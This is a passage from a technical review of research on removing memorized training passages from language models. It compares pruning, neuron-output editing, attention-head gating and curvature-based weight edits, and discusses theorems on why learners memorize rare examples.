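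| Slimming | Neurons | 31.9%, 23.22 | 58.0%, 20.14 |
| Hard concrete | Neurons | 8.7%, 31.75 | 13.7%, 26.98 |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.9%, 30.08 | 3.2%, 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1%, 23.02 | 6.5%, 22.73 |

In the 6.9B model, Subnet and BalancedSubnet both removed most of the recitation, but perplexity rose by 51% with Subnet and by only 17% with BalancedSubnet, which adds the penalty for marking shared weights. So at least some of the harm from other methods comes from a poor choice of weights.

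Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the removal as precise, but after BalancedSubnet, the 6.9B model had a higher perplexity than the unaltered 2.8B model. By this measure, removing the passages erased more than the larger model's whole advantage over the smaller one. They also chose the best settings for each method, and their main results for Pythia use perplexity as the only measure of general ability.

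Those results don't include altered prompts either. Sakarvadia and colleagues used only 50-token prompts and left other lengths to future work. BalancedSubnet might do better in a stress test than gradient ascent did, because it removes weights instead of adjusting them slightly. But if the mask covers only the weights the model needs to start reciting a passage from one prefix, the passage can still survive in the remaining weights.

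Their simplest successful method was further training on data without the inserted passages. In the small language models, this reduced recitation of both kinds of passage to zero and improved perplexity, for example from 56.9 to 51.7 in the noise experiment. Forgetting therefore didn't require a loss of ability in these models, although perplexity may have improved only because they hadn't finished learning ordinary text. Sakarvadia and colleagues consider the method too slow. In the noise experiment, it took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet.

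### Editing what a neuron writes

Pruning a neuron removes all its contributions, including those to unrelated text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead keep the neuron and change the vector it adds to the residual stream. The method requires a list of prefixes and the continuations the model reproduces after them.

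For a token *t* in an unwanted continuation, the method looks for neurons that appear to promote *t*. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and output vector *v*ᵢ, its direct contribution to the score of *t* is *a*ᵢ(*u*ₜ·*v*ᵢ), where *u*ₜ is the vector the model uses to score *t*. The method adjusts *v*ᵢ to make this contribution negative while changing the neuron's effect on all other tokens as little as possible.

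It can't change one token's score entirely on its own, because a model has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions. Each token therefore receives only a fraction *c*ₜ of the requested change. At the strength that Hakimi and colleagues used, a positive contribution is multiplied by

1 − 21*c*ₜ

If *c*ₜ is 0.2, a contribution of 1 becomes −3.2, so the neuron strongly suppresses the token. If *c*ₜ is 0.03, the same contribution becomes 0.37, so the neuron still promotes the token. The main version of the method therefore searches the continuation for positions where it can suppress the token most relative to the size of the change. It makes up to five or 20 updates, each to one neuron's vector.

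Hakimi and colleagues tested this on 634 continuations, each 20 tokens long, that OLMo-7B reproduced closely or exactly. They had also used 240 of these to develop the method. They generated 21 outputs from each original prefix, using greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at once. A continuation counted as recovered if any output was close enough to it. They compared the method with REVS, an earlier way of editing the same vectors.

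| | Up to 5 updates | Up to 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of updates | 5 | 19 | 376 |
| Recovered by greedy decoding | 14.5% | 1.1% | 12.6% |
| Recovered by any of 21 outputs | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct predictions of the same tokens lost in other text | 19.3% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Rise in perplexity after 100 combined edits (from 16.6) | 52.9 | 255.2 | 2.1 |

Except in the last row, the figures are for unlearning one continuation at a time, with the original weights restored before the next. The version with up to five updates changed accuracy on three general tests by less than 0.4 percentage points. But the fourth row shows substantial harm that those tests did not detect. It covers a sample of predictions that the model had previously gotten right and where the correct answer was one of the targeted tokens. With up to 20 updates, the model got more than half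 of them wrong. An edit that stops a model from writing "League" in the baseball notice could also make it avoid the word in a match report.

Combining edits caused more general damage. With up to five updates for each continuation, perplexity rose by 1.3 after 50 continuations, but by an average of 52.9 after 100. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 107.7 across three orders of the same 100 continuations. Although REVS made many more updates, it changed the weights much less overall.

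The advantage over REVS didn't hold for the other models. After up to five updates, 90% of the continuations were still recoverable from OLMo-1B, 73% from SmolLM-360M and 58% from Llama 2 7B. With REVS, the figures were 36%, 14% and 14%, but REVS reduced Llama 2's accuracy on the three general tests by four to nine percentage points.

All of the recovery tests started from the original prefix, and Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might recover more. They claim only to suppress a continuation, not to remove the information behind it. Since the method blocks a few chosen tokens, an obvious test would be to put those tokens in the prompt and see whether the model recites the rest. Some of Huang and colleagues' position changes would put them there. The test is also worth running because, with up to five updates, 91% of the edits were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32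 layers, so most of what the earlier layers compute from the prefix is unchanged.

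## Removing model parts without naming passages

Unlearning passages one by one requires a list of them, and nobody has a complete list of what a large model has memorized. Three studies instead removed parts of a model that seemed unnecessary for handling other text, and checked how much memorized text the model could still reproduce. They are the most direct challenge to the claim that removing memorization must harm a model's other abilities.

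### Switching off attention in one layer

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off the attention in one layer at a time by making each position attend only to itself. Each head then passes on only the vector it computed for that position (its value), without blending in those of earlier positions, so the layer can't move any information between positions. The later layers still receive a vector of a familiar kind. Setting the layer's attention output to zero would have been simpler, but Menta explains in a blog post about the study that this disturbs the later layers so much that the model produces gibberish.

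The researchers tested every layer of six models: GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They used 15,000 passages for each family, and every model size in that family could recite more than 90% of them. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to produce the next 32. To measure general ability, the researchers used perplexity on Wikipedia text and four tests: ARC-Easy (school science questions), PIQA (practical knowledge about everyday objects), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending for a short description) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

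Bypassing an early layer left the model reciting almost nothing, but the model also wrote incoherent text, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the model (layers 18 to 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B) significantly reduced recitation and left test scores close to their original level. A few of the altered models did better than the original on LAMBADA. The paper's main text plots these scores but doesn't list them, and it calls the loss of accuracy negligible.

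The bypass had less effect on recitation in larger models. This may be partly because the researchers used the same passages for every size. If Pythia 1.4B can recite a passage, Pythia 12B has probably memorized it very securely, so the larger model could tolerate more disturbance before making a mistake. Menta and colleagues suggest bypassing several layers at once, but they didn't test this.

They also offer a mathematical reason why depth matters. If *v* is the normal output of a layer at the last position and *v*′ is the output with the bypass, then

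‖*v*′ − *v*‖ ≤ (1 + ‖*W*‖) *M* (1 − *α*) + *e*

Here *α* is the attention that the position would normally give itself, and *M* is the largest distance between its value vector and any other. ‖*W*‖ is the most that the MLP can magnify a vector, and *e* is an approximation error. If *α* is close to 1, the position was already attending mostly to itself, so the bypass changes little. A second theorem shows that the next layer can magnify the difference, so a change lower in the model can grow through more layers.

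These formulas give only upper limits, so a higher limit for one layer doesn't mean the actual change is larger there. They could help explain why early layers are fragile. But they apply equally to memorized and other text, so they don't explain why bypassing a late layer would harm recitation more than other abilities.

Dentan and colleagues see the result as consistent with their finding that upper layers are distinctive for recalled text. But the difference could also come from the tests. A PIQA question offers two answers, and a slight disturbance will rarely reverse the model's choice between them. A slight disturbance is much more likely to spoil recitation, since independent errors in 3% of tokens would leave only 38% of the 32-token suffixes intact.

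Menta and colleagues also used two other measures of memorization. The first is the share of generated tokens that match the training text position by position, so a single extra word can make everything after it count as wrong. The second is more informative because it adds up the model's uncertainty about each suffix token given the correct preceding text, so one mistake can't affect the rest. Bypassing later layers increased this uncertainty, even though the model had the correct text up to each token. Measuring the increase on equally predictable text that the model hadn't memorized would show whether the effect was specific to memorization.

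GPT-Neo 1.3B also had little accuracy to lose on HellaSwag, since it scored below 40% before any parts were removed and guessing scores 25%. Menta and colleagues found smaller losses on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which they class as reasoning, than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which they class as language understanding. They suggest that many layers' attention contributes "almost exclusively to memorization". However, PIQA and ARC-Easy questions are mostly short and depend heavily on knowledge, whereas LAMBADA was designed to require a longer context. Accuracy may have fallen more on HellaSwag and LAMBADA because they need more information from earlier positions.

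### Learning which heads a benchmark can spare

Switching off a whole layer removes useful heads along with dispensable ones. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead trained a gate for every head in the model. The gate has an adjustable number *α*, which a function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(*α*) is above 0.5, the head works normally, and if not, its output is zero. The model's own weights stay fixed while the gates train to minimize

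max(0, *L*_gated − *L*_original − log *r*) + *λ* Σ σ(*α*)

The two losses measure how well the model predicts a benchmark text with and without the gates, and *r* is the perplexity ratio the researchers allow. They set *r* to 1, so log *r* is zero, and the first term is zero as long as the pruned model predicts the text at least as well as the original. The second term adds a small penalty for every open gate, with *λ* set to 0.0001. All the gates start open, and training closes those whose heads contribute too little to prediction to outweigh the penalty.

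A gate that can only be open or shut gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in *α* usually has no effect. The researchers therefore used the open-or-shut gates to run the model and the smooth function σ to calculate the gradients. They trained for 1,000 steps on batches of eight sequences and kept the set of gates that gave the lowest ratio of gated to original loss on any single batch. A single batch is a noisy basis for this choice, but they calculated the final scores on a separate part of the benchmark, so a lucky batch can't explain the good results.

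The next table shows the results when they trained the gates on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five attempts.

| Model and pruning | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Sequences recited at 16, 32 and 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, none | 0 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590; 5,540; 4,800 |
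| GPT-2-XL, learned | 729 | 9.16 | 315; 473; 1,103 |
| GPT-2-XL, random | 729 | 146.82 | 140; 330; 910 |
| Pythia 2.8B, none | 0 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000; 20,000; 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B, learned | 396 | 7.32 | 4,726; 2,875; 4,770 |
| Pythia 2.8B, random | 396 | 18.30 | 5,365; 4,326; 4,661 |
| Pythia 6.9B, none | 0 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000; 20,000; 20,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B, learned | 374 | 6.73 | 4,221; 3,500; 4,202 |
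| Pythia 6.9B, random | 374 | 17.20 | 4,905; 4,751; 4,310 |

The learned gates reduced recitation by 76% to 94% and slightly improved perplexity. Pruning heads at random reduced recitation by a similar amount but badly damaged prediction, so the choice of heads mattered mainly for keeping the model usable.

This is expected, since the gate objective contains nothing about memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorization is distributed across the attention heads, because removing different sets of heads always suppresses it. But reciting 32 tokens exactly may just be a demanding task that fails after almost any large change. GPT-2-XL kept 8.5% of its 32-token recitations. If its errors were independent, it still got about 93% of the tokens right, much as when Eichin and colleagues switched off a single head.

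They also trained gates on LAMBADA, and fewer of them closed. GPT-2-XL lost 558 heads, its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 61.5%, and the number of sequences it recited at 32 tokens fell to 1,133. Pythia 2.8B lost 249 heads and recited 6,995 sequences. The published counts for random pruning of GPT-2-XL are the same in both experiments, even though one removed 729 heads and the other 558. At least one set of counts is probably wrong, but this doesn't affect the results for learned pruning.

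The results for different lengths suggest that some of GPT-2-XL's memory survived. With the WikiText gates, the model kept 6% of its recitations at 16 tokens, 9% at 32 and 23% at 50. If pruning had only caused scattered errors, the model should have kept a smaller share of the longer recitations. The share probably rose because the prefix also gets longer, which helps the weakened model retrieve the passage. The passages that the original model could recite at 50 tokens may also have been more securely memorized. Pythia's results show no such trend.

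### Sharply focused attention

To explain the drop in recitation, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked at how concentrated each head's attention is. A head's weights over positions add up to 1, so when one weight is close to 1, the head copies information from a single position instead of blending several. The researchers count a head as saturated at a position if its largest weight there is above 0.95.

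In the intact models, saturation was 1.4 times as common on memorized text as on other text in Pythia 2.8B and 1.76 times as common in GPT-2-XL. Saturated heads were also more likely to focus on the same positions as one another. The researchers propose that these heads jointly push the model towards the memorized token. Pruning removes part of this push, so the model becomes less confident, eventually picks a different token and stops reproducing the passage.

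Their measurements fit this account. After pruning, saturation per remaining head fell by 32.5% on memorized text and 22.5% on other text in Pythia 2.8B, and by 30.4% and 7.0% in GPT-2-XL. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized text, so the top token went from about 6,600 times as probable as the next one to about 37 times. On other text, the gap barely changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. The pruned model was still much more confident on memorized text than on other text, which is another sign that it retained some of the memorized text.

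The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely, partly because removing the other heads altered the attention of at least some of them. In Pythia 2.8B, entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, added up to 2,130 over all 1,024 heads before pruning and 2,290 over the remaining 628 afterwards. Entropy can't be negative, so the total couldn't have risen if the remaining heads hadn't changed. Removing sharply focused heads could also have raised the average. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro rule this out because the gate objective doesn't consider focus, but the heads that WikiText could spare might happen to be the focused ones.

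The researchers acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. Saturation, agreement between heads and confidence all fell together, so any of them could have caused the others, or the pruning could have caused all three separately. Predictable text, such as a repeated list, may also produce sharp attention even if the model hasn't memorized it. The researchers leave a comparison with equally predictable but unmemorized text to future work. Another useful test would be to keep every head, force the saturated ones to spread their attention, and see whether the model stops reciting.

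### Curvature and how to estimate it

The third method splits a weight matrix into directions, which are patterns of change across many weights at once. It deletes the directions that few texts use and removes no layers or heads. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found these directions by measuring how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values.

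Once training has brought the loss to its minimum, moving the weights a distance *d* in some direction raises the loss by about ½*hd*², where *h* is the curvature in that direction. With a curvature of 8, moving by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss, but with a curvature of 0.02 it adds only 0.0001. Keeping the loss low therefore requires precise weights in the first direction but not in the second.

Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can make a model lose an exact match. Averaging over many texts reverses this. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and zero on the others, its average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 2 on every text has a higher average, 2, although the first direction matters far more to its own text. Averaging therefore dilutes the curvature of directions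 for individual examples. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out, but the kind of curvature they use is never negative, so it cannot cancel.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, and a complete description of its curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or 1.6 quadrillion numbers. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, replaces this with two much smaller tables, which together contain 116 million numbers for the same matrix. *CrispEdit* (2026), a paper on a method for editing language models, uses K-FAC for the same reason.

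K-FAC works because the gradient of a weight matrix has a simple form. If the vector *a* goes into the matrix and the gradient *g* comes back to its output during training, the gradient for the weight in row *i* and column *j* is *g*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. Now take a direction that combines an output pattern *u* with an input pattern *v*. Its average curvature is approximately the average of (*u*·*g*)²(*v*·*a*)². K-FAC averages the two factors separately and multiplies the results:

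curvature ≈ average of (*u*·*g*)² × average of (*v*·*a*)²

The first average requires only a table of how the entries of *g* vary together, and the second a similar table for *a*.

K-FAC multiplies the averages of the two factors, which ignores any tendency for both to be large on the same text. For example, suppose both factors equal 10 on one text in a thousand and zero elsewhere. The true average of their product is 0.1, but the product of their averages is 0.0001. K-FAC may therefore rank directions used for a single passage even lower than it should, an error that would help in finding memorized text.

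### Deleting the directions that few texts use

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They ran about 20 million tokens of its training data through the model to fill in the K-FAC tables, without marking which passages it had memorized. From each table, they calculated a set of standard patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength. The weight matrix is then a sum over all pairs of output and input patterns:

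*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

The estimated curvature of a pair is the product of its two strengths. The researchers ranked the pairs by curvature, kept the top pairs that together made up 60% of the total, set *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest and rebuilt the matrix. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

The edit doesn't require a list of passages, but the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, trying different layers to see which worked. They tested the result on 500 other passages from the training data and on 512 historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

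| OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Truncation by singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet, a method from Sakarvadia and colleagues, searches for the weights behind a given list of passages. After learning from 500 training passages, it worked on other passages of the same kind but much less well on quotations. The curvature edit reduced memorization of both, which supports the idea that memorized texts of different kinds depend on the same broad part of the weights.

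It's less clear that curvature is the best way to find that part. The third row shows a simpler method, which splits a matrix into components and drops the smallest ones, without using any data. It did about as well as the curvature edit and had a slightly lower perplexity. In the 1B model, however, the curvature edit was better on quotations: the model completed 27.7% of them after that edit and 39.6% after the simpler one. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may remove many of the same directions.

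Both edits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, nearly to the unedited 1B model's 23.19.

The researchers got a better result with an image classifier trained on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of the false labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a classifier trained without false labels reached 77.2%. Removing memorization improved this model, but false labels are an easy case, like the false totals in the addition experiment.

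### Whether the passages are gone or only disrupted

The two attention methods leave every weight in place, so anyone who has the model can switch the heads or layers back on and recover the passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro therefore describe pruning as a safeguard applied when the model runs, not as unlearning. The curvature edit deletes part of the weights, but only in three layers.

Merullo and colleagues also counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the edited model's output into the training text. The output came within 25% of the original for only 8.8% of the training passages, and matched it exactly for 3.4%. On average, this edit distance was about 70% of the passage's length. Most failures were therefore more serious than a single wrong word followed by a correct recitation, which would have produced a much smaller distance.

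The published samples show several kinds of failure. After part of Emily Dickinson's poem "'Heaven' is what I cannot reach", the edited model wrote new lines in the same style, with dashes and exclamation marks. On a web page that listed HTML headings, it continued the count to a seventh heading where the original page switched to italic text. In both cases, the model seems to have used ordinary prediction when it could not reproduce the memorized text. But in the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, it only added "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued with "were proud to say that they". An exact-match test would count this as a failure too.

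Moving the start or end of the prompt also recovered some of the text, raising the average longest match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, out of 48. The researchers don't claim to have fully removed the passages, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

A better test for all three methods would be to give the altered model the correct text before each suffix token and compare the probability it assigns to that token with the probability a control model assigns. If the altered model's probabilities were still much higher, the method would have interrupted the recitation without removing what the model had learned.

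### Reasoning, facts and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues measured a much wider range of abilities than the other two studies did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests.

| What the test requires | Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| | Web of lies | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
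| | Deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Finding an answer in a supplied text | BoolQ | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Recalling a fact | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| | PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| | Multi-step sums | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The curvature edit harmed logical reasoning and reading little but substantially harmed fact recall and arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model correctly worked out, in the same words as the original model, that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

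The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the averages suggest, because on some tests the model had little ability to lose even before editing. It scored 15.2% on tracking seven shuffled objects, where guessing gets about 14%. The tests in the table are better evidence, since the model scored well above chance on them, but even there a right answer doesn't always mean sound reasoning. In the paper's example of an improvement, the original and edited models make the same mistake evaluating part of a Boolean expression. The original model also misreads an "and" as an "or", while the edited model keeps the "and". The edited model gets the right answer despite its mistake because anything joined to "False" by "and" is false.

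Accuracy did fall on some reasoning tests, from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 70.8% to 62.4% on judging whether directions lead back to the start. Both tasks may need exact counts, so accuracy could have fallen for the same reason it did on arithmetic.

The model could still name a country's largest city about as often as before, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds of facts they tested roughly by how often they appear in training data, using measurements from an earlier OLMo model, and found much larger losses among the rarer kinds.

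Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized particular sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either would give the directions used for arithmetic a low average curvature, because the average depends on how often the sampled texts use a direction. If only a small part of the 20 million tokens involved calculation, the edit would delete even a general method of addition along with the memorized passages. The researchers could test this by estimating the curvature again from a sample with many more sums. If the edited model could then do arithmetic but still couldn't recite memorized passages, the original loss would have come from the choice of sample.

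BalancedSubnet did much less harm to facts and arithmetic, so suppressing recitation of the training passages didn't require that loss. But it lowered the model's accuracy from 77.2% to 58.8% on a test of adjective order and from 84.0% to 66.4% on judging whether statements about sport were plausible. When it suppressed a memorized passage, the model often wrote "measure" over and over.

### Which abilities count as general

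The tests in the two attention studies could easily have missed losses like these. Neither study tested arithmetic, and perplexity on Wikipedia text averages rare facts with a much larger number of easy words. ARC-Easy requires knowledge, but the model only has to recognize the right answer among several, which is easier than naming a company's chief executive without any options.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also reported performance only on the benchmark used to choose the heads, so they don't show how removing the heads chosen on WikiText affected LAMBADA, or the reverse. Using separate parts of WikiText to choose heads and test the model prevents the gates from fitting particular articles, but not from fitting Wikipedia's style. In GPT-2-XL, the WikiText gates removed 729 heads and the LAMBADA gates removed 558, so the LAMBADA gates kept at least 171 of the heads that the WikiText gates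 removed. If the model needs those heads for LAMBADA, removing them made it worse at predicting the last word of a story, even though it improved on Wikipedia articles.

Menta and colleagues didn't train anything on their benchmarks, but they used the same scores to identify the harmless layers and to show that bypassing them was harmless. Luck is unlikely to explain their result, because the pattern held across a range of upper layers in six models. Merullo and colleagues chose their settings by recitation and overall performance, then examined individual abilities in detail and found the clearest losses.

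How much those losses count against separation depends on whether facts are treated as general ability or memorized content. Menta calls memorizing well-known facts desirable, and most users would want a model to know who runs a company. A developer who agrees has to count the lost facts as damage. One could also class facts as memorized content, since no model can work out a chief executive's name from general principles. The edit would then seem to separate memorized content from general ability much better. Lost arithmetic is harder to dismiss this way, because the answer to a new sum can't come from a memorized copy.

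## Theorems and training methods on keeping memorization separate

Removing memorized text from a finished model damages the model. A training method that kept this text separate from the start might avoid that damage, unless learning well requires memorization under any method. Two theorems show that some tasks do require it. How far the theorems apply to language models depends on the kind of text the model has memorized.

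### Why a learner has to memorize rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) studies classification, in which a learner uses labelled examples to label new ones. Real data contain many small subgroups, such as photographs of an uncommon bird seen from behind. Their sizes are long-tailed, meaning that a few are common and many are so rare that a training set contains only one example of each, or none.

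Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, and 100 of them are each the only example of their subgroup. Fifty of these subgroups each make up one in 1,000 photographs in the population, and the other fifty each make up one in a million. The learner can label a subgroup correctly only if it has memorized the label of its one example. If it memorizes none of the 100, it mislabels an extra 5% of new photographs. Almost all of these errors come from the first fifty subgroups, so memorizing the other fifty labels barely helps. But the learner has seen each of these subgroups only once, so it can't tell which labels are worth memorizing and has to memorize all 100 to avoid these errors.

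Feldman uses a counterfactual definition of memorization, comparing training with and without a single example. The theorem is:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

Here *τ*₁ is the expected share of new data from a subgroup that appears once in the training set. Feldman's example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the *i*th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and *τ*₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Multiplying the number of these examples by *τ*₁ gives an extra error of about 8 percentage points for a learner that fits none of them (Feldman gives 7).

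The result requires that the rest of the data not reveal the label, and that a large share of the data come from subgroups just common enough to appear about once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how well such settings represent typical datasets. Feldman and a colleague did find some direct evidence in image classifiers, which became significantly less accurate when memorized examples were removed from the training set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

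In a language model, the label is the next token. The argument therefore applies to a fact that appears only once in the training data, such as the name of a small company's chief executive. To answer a question about that fact, the model has to store the name, but it doesn't have to store the sentence it came from.

### Why a learner may have to store useless details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove something stronger. On some tasks, any sufficiently accurate learner has to store nearly all the information in many of its examples, including details that are no use for prediction. One of these tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction:

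1. Each subgroup has a hidden reference string of random bits.
2. A training example gives the subgroup's name, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors flip a fixed share of the bits.
3. In the test, the learner sees the beginning of one of the strings again, with a new length and new errors, and has to predict the next bit.

If the learner has only one example from a subgroup, it has to keep every bit it has seen, because the test could require any of them. It has to keep the errors too, because a single example isn't enough to identify which bits are wrong.

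To count only the useless details, Brown and colleagues measure *I*(*X*; *M* | *P*). This is how much the model *M* would reveal about the training set *X* to someone who already knew the data distribution *P*, including every reference string. For this task, with as many examples as subgroups, they prove that

*I*(*X*; *M* | *P*) ≥ (1 − o(1)) *H*(*X*_S | *P*)

*H*(*X*_S | *P*) is the information that someone who knew *P* would still lack about the examples seen only once, and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as the task grows and the learner's error approaches the minimum.

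As a rough example, suppose there are 1,000 subgroups and 1,000 training examples averaging 500 bits each, with 10% of the bits flipped. About 37% of the subgroups appear exactly once. Recording which of 500 bits are flipped takes about 235 bits, so the examples from these subgroups contain about 86,000 bits of useless information in total, and a nearly optimal learner has to store most of it. Even the best learner gets about a third of its predictions wrong for these subgroups, partly because the bit to be predicted is often beyond the end of the training example.

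The proof assumes that the subgroups are independent, so learning one string gives no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, where passages share grammar and vocabulary, but they expect weaker results to hold without this assumption. The proof also requires the learner to be nearly as accurate as the amount of data allows. With enough data, every subgroup appears several times, so none is represented by a single example.

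The theorem is about information in a model's weights, which may be impossible to extract with a prompt. However, on a related task with artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered more than 97% of the bits of examples that small classifiers had seen only once. They leave open how well such attacks would work in general.

### Whether the theorems cover repeated passages

Language models mostly recite passages that appear many times in their training data. Feldman's full theorem also covers these repeated passages. It adds a penalty *τ*_ℓ for each distinct item that appears ℓ times and that the model gets wrong. This penalty tends to rise with ℓ because, in the theorem, the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If a software licence makes up a thousandth of the training text, it will make up about a thousandth of the test text too, and a model that can't predict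 it will lose accuracy there.

A developer who doesn't want the model to recite the licence wouldn't count this as a loss. The theorem doesn't imply that a model that fails on the licence must also do worse on other text. The licence wouldn't count as memorized by Feldman's definition, because a model trained without one of the 1,000 copies could still learn it from the other 999.

Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case either. If the examples contain no errors, its lower bound falls to zero. The learner still has to store the reference strings, but they are part of the distribution, so they don't count as useless details. A licence that appears word for word all over the web is similar, since its wording is a stable feature of web text.

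A learner also needs to store fewer useless details as it sees more examples of a subgroup. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated the rate in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. For examples with *d* features, the information the learner must store about *n* examples from one subgroup falls roughly as *d*/*n* in one task. In another, it falls as *d*/4ⁿ, so each additional example cuts it by three-quarters.

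But these examples are independent draws, each with its own irrelevant details, so the learner can compare them to find what they have in common. Exact copies repeat the irrelevant details too, so comparing them doesn't show which details are irrelevant. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that models memorize a passage better when it appears more often.

The theorems support only a narrow version of the claim that no training method can avoid memorization. A learner has to store something about individual examples to do as well as possible on rare subjects. The theorems don't imply that a good language model has to recite heavily repeated passages, or store them in weights it also uses for other things.

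### Removing repeated stories after standard training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to control where a model stores repeated text. They first tested how well removing memorized text works after standard training. They trained a 24-layer model with about 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The training data included 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each, about 16 million tokens in total. The repeated stories made up 39% of the data, a much larger share than 100 documents would have in a web corpus. In a second version of the data, the 100 repeated texts also contained random sequences of tokens.

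They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated texts and switched them off. They used two methods: hard concrete, one of the pruning methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, and integrated gradients, which estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients. With either method, removing the natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random sequences did. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random sequences but left much of the memorization of natural stories in place.

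The second finding is not entirely clear, because Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the loss rose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on a random token should rise to about 10.8 once the model has forgotten it. The loss on a forgotten story should rise only to the loss on a new story, which is far lower. Random text would therefore show more forgetting even if the method removed both kinds completely. The greater harm to new stories is better evidence that the model stores natural text in neurons it also needs for other text.

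Their theoretical explanation is that training tends to find solutions with small weights. In the simple network they analyse, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Storing a passage as one new change of size 1 adds 1 to this sum. Spreading the same change over ten directions that the network already uses, with 0.1 in each, adds only about 0.1. Training therefore spreads the passage over the network's general-purpose weights.

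The proof by Ghosal and colleagues covers a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, and it assumes that spreading the change out in this way is enough to memorize the passage. It therefore supports much less than their conclusion that entanglement is inherent to current training methods.

### Forcing memorization into fixed neurons

One way to keep memorization separate is to decide in advance which neurons may memorize. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a general group and a memorization group. Training on repeated stories updated only the memorization group's weights, while training on all other stories updated only the general group's. This is called gradient masking, because it blocks part of each update. All the neurons remained active whenever the model made a prediction.

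The model learned more slowly than one with standard training and ended with a significantly worse validation loss (the loss on new stories), even with all its neurons in place. This is probably because the repeated stories also teach ordinary language, but the general neurons could learn nothing from them. Those stories made up more than a third of the training text in this experiment.

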